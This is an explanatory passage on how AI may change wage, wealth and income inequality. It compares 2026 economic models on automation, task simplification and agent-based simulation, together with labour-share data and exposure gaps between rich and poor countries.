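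The size of these effects comes largely from Rockall and colleagues' assumption that AI would raise capital's share of income by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. They chose this figure to compare the two technologies fairly and did not estimate how much work AI will take over. The model also keeps everyone employed in the same occupation, allows only some households to invest in capital, and leaves out new kinds of job.

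In a more detailed version of the model, firms choose how much AI to adopt. They save most by automating expensive work, so AI spreads further than in the basic model, productivity gains are larger and wealth inequality rises more. In this version, Rockall and colleagues estimate that a 15% tax on capital would lower the wage Gini by 3.4 points and the wealth Gini by 3.7 points, after transfers, but would also cut output by 26.9% and average pay by 11.8%. The losses are so large because the tax discourages firms from adopting AI. They would be much smaller if adoption responded less to the tax than the model assumes.

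### AI that makes work easier

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, forecast a much larger fall in wage inequality, for a different reason. They estimated their model from records of Americans whom a government survey has followed since 1979, including their skills, jobs and pay. Workers in the model can change occupation and learn new skills, and AI affects their tasks in three ways:

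- augmentation, which makes everyone who does the task more productive
- automation, which lets software do the task instead
- simplification, which lowers the skill the task requires

Simplification mainly helps workers who fall short of a task's requirements. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that a worker whose skill is one point below a task's requirement, on a seven-point scale, is 4.3% less productive at it than at a task they are qualified for. If AI lowered the requirement by one point, that worker would no longer be at a disadvantage, but a colleague who already met the requirement would gain nothing.

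They used language models to rate how much AI could augment, automate and simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. The 90/10 ratio falls by 13% in the slow case, 24% in the moderate case and 33% in the rapid case. In the moderate case, a ratio of 5 would become 3.8, and average pay would rise by about 28%. Augmentation adds 22% to average pay and automation adds 8%, while simplification subtracts 3% because workers learn less from doing easier tasks.

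Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. Augmentation and automation raise productivity more in some occupations than in others, but the price of what those occupations produce falls, which offsets most of the effect on relative pay. Workers can also change occupations. In Rockall and colleagues' model, by contrast, displaced professionals cannot change occupations, so automation alone is enough to narrow pay gaps. Wage inequality falls in both models, but in theirs professionals lose pay, while in the other low-paid workers catch up and average pay rises.

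Experiments give simplification some support, since beginners often gain most from AI on well-defined tasks. Althoff and Reichardt also point to radiology, where about two-thirds of American departments use AI. Between 2016 and 2024, radiologists' employment grew by 23.2%, compared with 9.8% for all occupations, while their pay grew by 30.1%, compared with 36.9%. Simplification should produce this combination of faster job growth and slower pay growth. But one occupation is weak evidence, and an ageing population would also raise the demand for scans.

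Employment records since 2022 fit the forecast less well. If AI were already making exposed jobs easier to enter, employers should be hiring more inexperienced people for them, but payroll data show fewer young workers in those jobs. The forecast describes an economy that has finished adjusting, so it could still be compatible with these data. But Althoff and Reichardt leave out unemployment, and the fall in junior hiring suggests that the adjustment could be slow and hard on beginners.

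Althoff and Reichardt's main forecast assumes that everyone uses AI. In another version, adopting it takes time and training, so a firm loses 28% of output for workers in the lowest quarter of learning ability and 22% for those in the highest. They chose these figures to match how AI use differs by education within occupations. The 90/10 ratio still falls by 15% in the moderate case, but average pay rises by only 0.3%. Because average pay barely grows, gains for low-paid workers must be mostly offset by losses for better-paid ones.

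The ranking of occupations also changes. In the moderate forecast, total pay falls in office and administrative work and in business and financial work, and rises most in building maintenance and construction. Average pay rises most for cleaning and maintenance workers, although fewer people do the work. Occupations exposed to neither AI nor remote work would therefore be among those that gain most.

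### A simulation with AI agents as workers

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, reached the opposite conclusion by simulating 1,000 Chinese workers. Each worker is a software agent with an age, occupation and wage, and a language model determines how it responds to AI, such as by learning new skills or changing occupation. Both the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the top tenth's average pay to the bottom tenth's kept rising over repeated rounds.

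The simulation's rules account for much of this. Agents in highly exposed occupations have a 54% chance of changing occupation or leaving work, and those who stay lose 25% of their pay. An agent who learns new skills earns 21% more, while an employed agent who tries and fails loses 5%. The simulation has no firms and no market for goods, so cheaper production cannot raise demand for anyone's work. Hu and colleagues repeated the simulation 30 times and tried other language models, which rules out chance and the choice of model as the cause. Neither check tests the pay cuts and premiums written into the rules, so the result is weak evidence about what will happen to wages in the real economy.

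### Income from capital

Wage figures leave out profits, dividends, interest and rent. Suppose that in the economy of 100 workers, the 30 professionals exposed to both shocks also each receive $20,000 a year from shares, and nobody else owns any. The Gini for total income is then 0.241.

If AI lets firms cut these professionals' pay by 10% and pay out the savings as dividends, each professional loses $9,000 in pay and gains $9,000 from shares. The wage Gini falls from 0.195 to 0.171, but the Gini for total income does not change. If the firms cut clerical pay by 10% instead, wage inequality barely changes, but each professional gains $3,000 from shares and the Gini for total income rises noticeably, to 0.250.

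In the example, all 30 professionals are equally rich. In reality, juniors own few shares, so the same change would leave many of them worse off while their senior colleagues gained.

The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In American businesses outside farming, it was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, a record low at the time (Quartz, 2026). It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026) and to 52.7% in the third, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

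If the labour share had stayed at its first-quarter level, pay in the third quarter would have been about 1.9% higher for the same output (53.7 ÷ 52.7 = 1.019). Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay by 0.7% after inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations grew much faster, by 17.8% over the year to the second quarter, the fastest growth since late 2021.

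These figures fit the task model, in which automation always lowers workers' share of income, but they do not show that AI is responsible. The labour share has been falling for decades, and GDN Online, a news site, attributes this partly to weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs overseas. Torsten Slok of Apollo thinks large technology companies have had most of the gains. The profit figure cannot show whether other companies gained too, because it covers all nonfinancial corporations together. Quarterly figures also change for reasons unrelated to technology, and the Bureau revises them.

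If the fall continues, wage inequality will become a less complete measure of who gains from AI. Acemoglu disagrees with Rockall and colleagues about whether AI will narrow pay gaps, but they all expect owners of capital to gain relative to people who live on their pay. Althoff and Reichardt left capital income out of their model, but acknowledge that owners of capital might benefit disproportionately. They also suggest that cheap AI tools could help small businesses compete with large ones, which would spread profits more widely.

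### Rich and poor countries

In their research review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. Within high-income countries, 8.5% of women's jobs are highly exposed, compared with 3.9% of men's.

Low exposure protects workers in poor countries from losing their jobs to AI, but it also limits how much AI can raise their productivity. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) models the world economy, allowing for differences in countries' preparedness for AI and access to it. It finds that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

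AI could raise average income in both rich and poor countries and still increase inequality between them. Suppose it adds 10% to average income in a rich country where people earn $60,000 on average, and 5% in a poor one where they earn $2,000. Average income would rise by $6,000 in the rich country and $100 in the poor one, and the ratio between the two would go from 30 to 31.4.

Data on actual AI use suggest that the gains within poorer countries will also be uneven. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) valued the time that AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. They found that AI use in developing economies is mostly confined to a small group of professionals. Countries where English is not an official language face an additional barrier.

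Saving time may not raise output or pay, because workers may spend the time on low-value tasks and employers may use the savings to cut staff. But if it does raise incomes, the first people to benefit in poor countries will be professionals who already earn far more than most people there.

AI could narrow pay gaps in rich countries while widening them elsewhere. If it lowered professionals' pay in the United States or Britain, wage inequality there would fall. In a country where few people have office jobs, it could mainly raise the incomes of the few who do.
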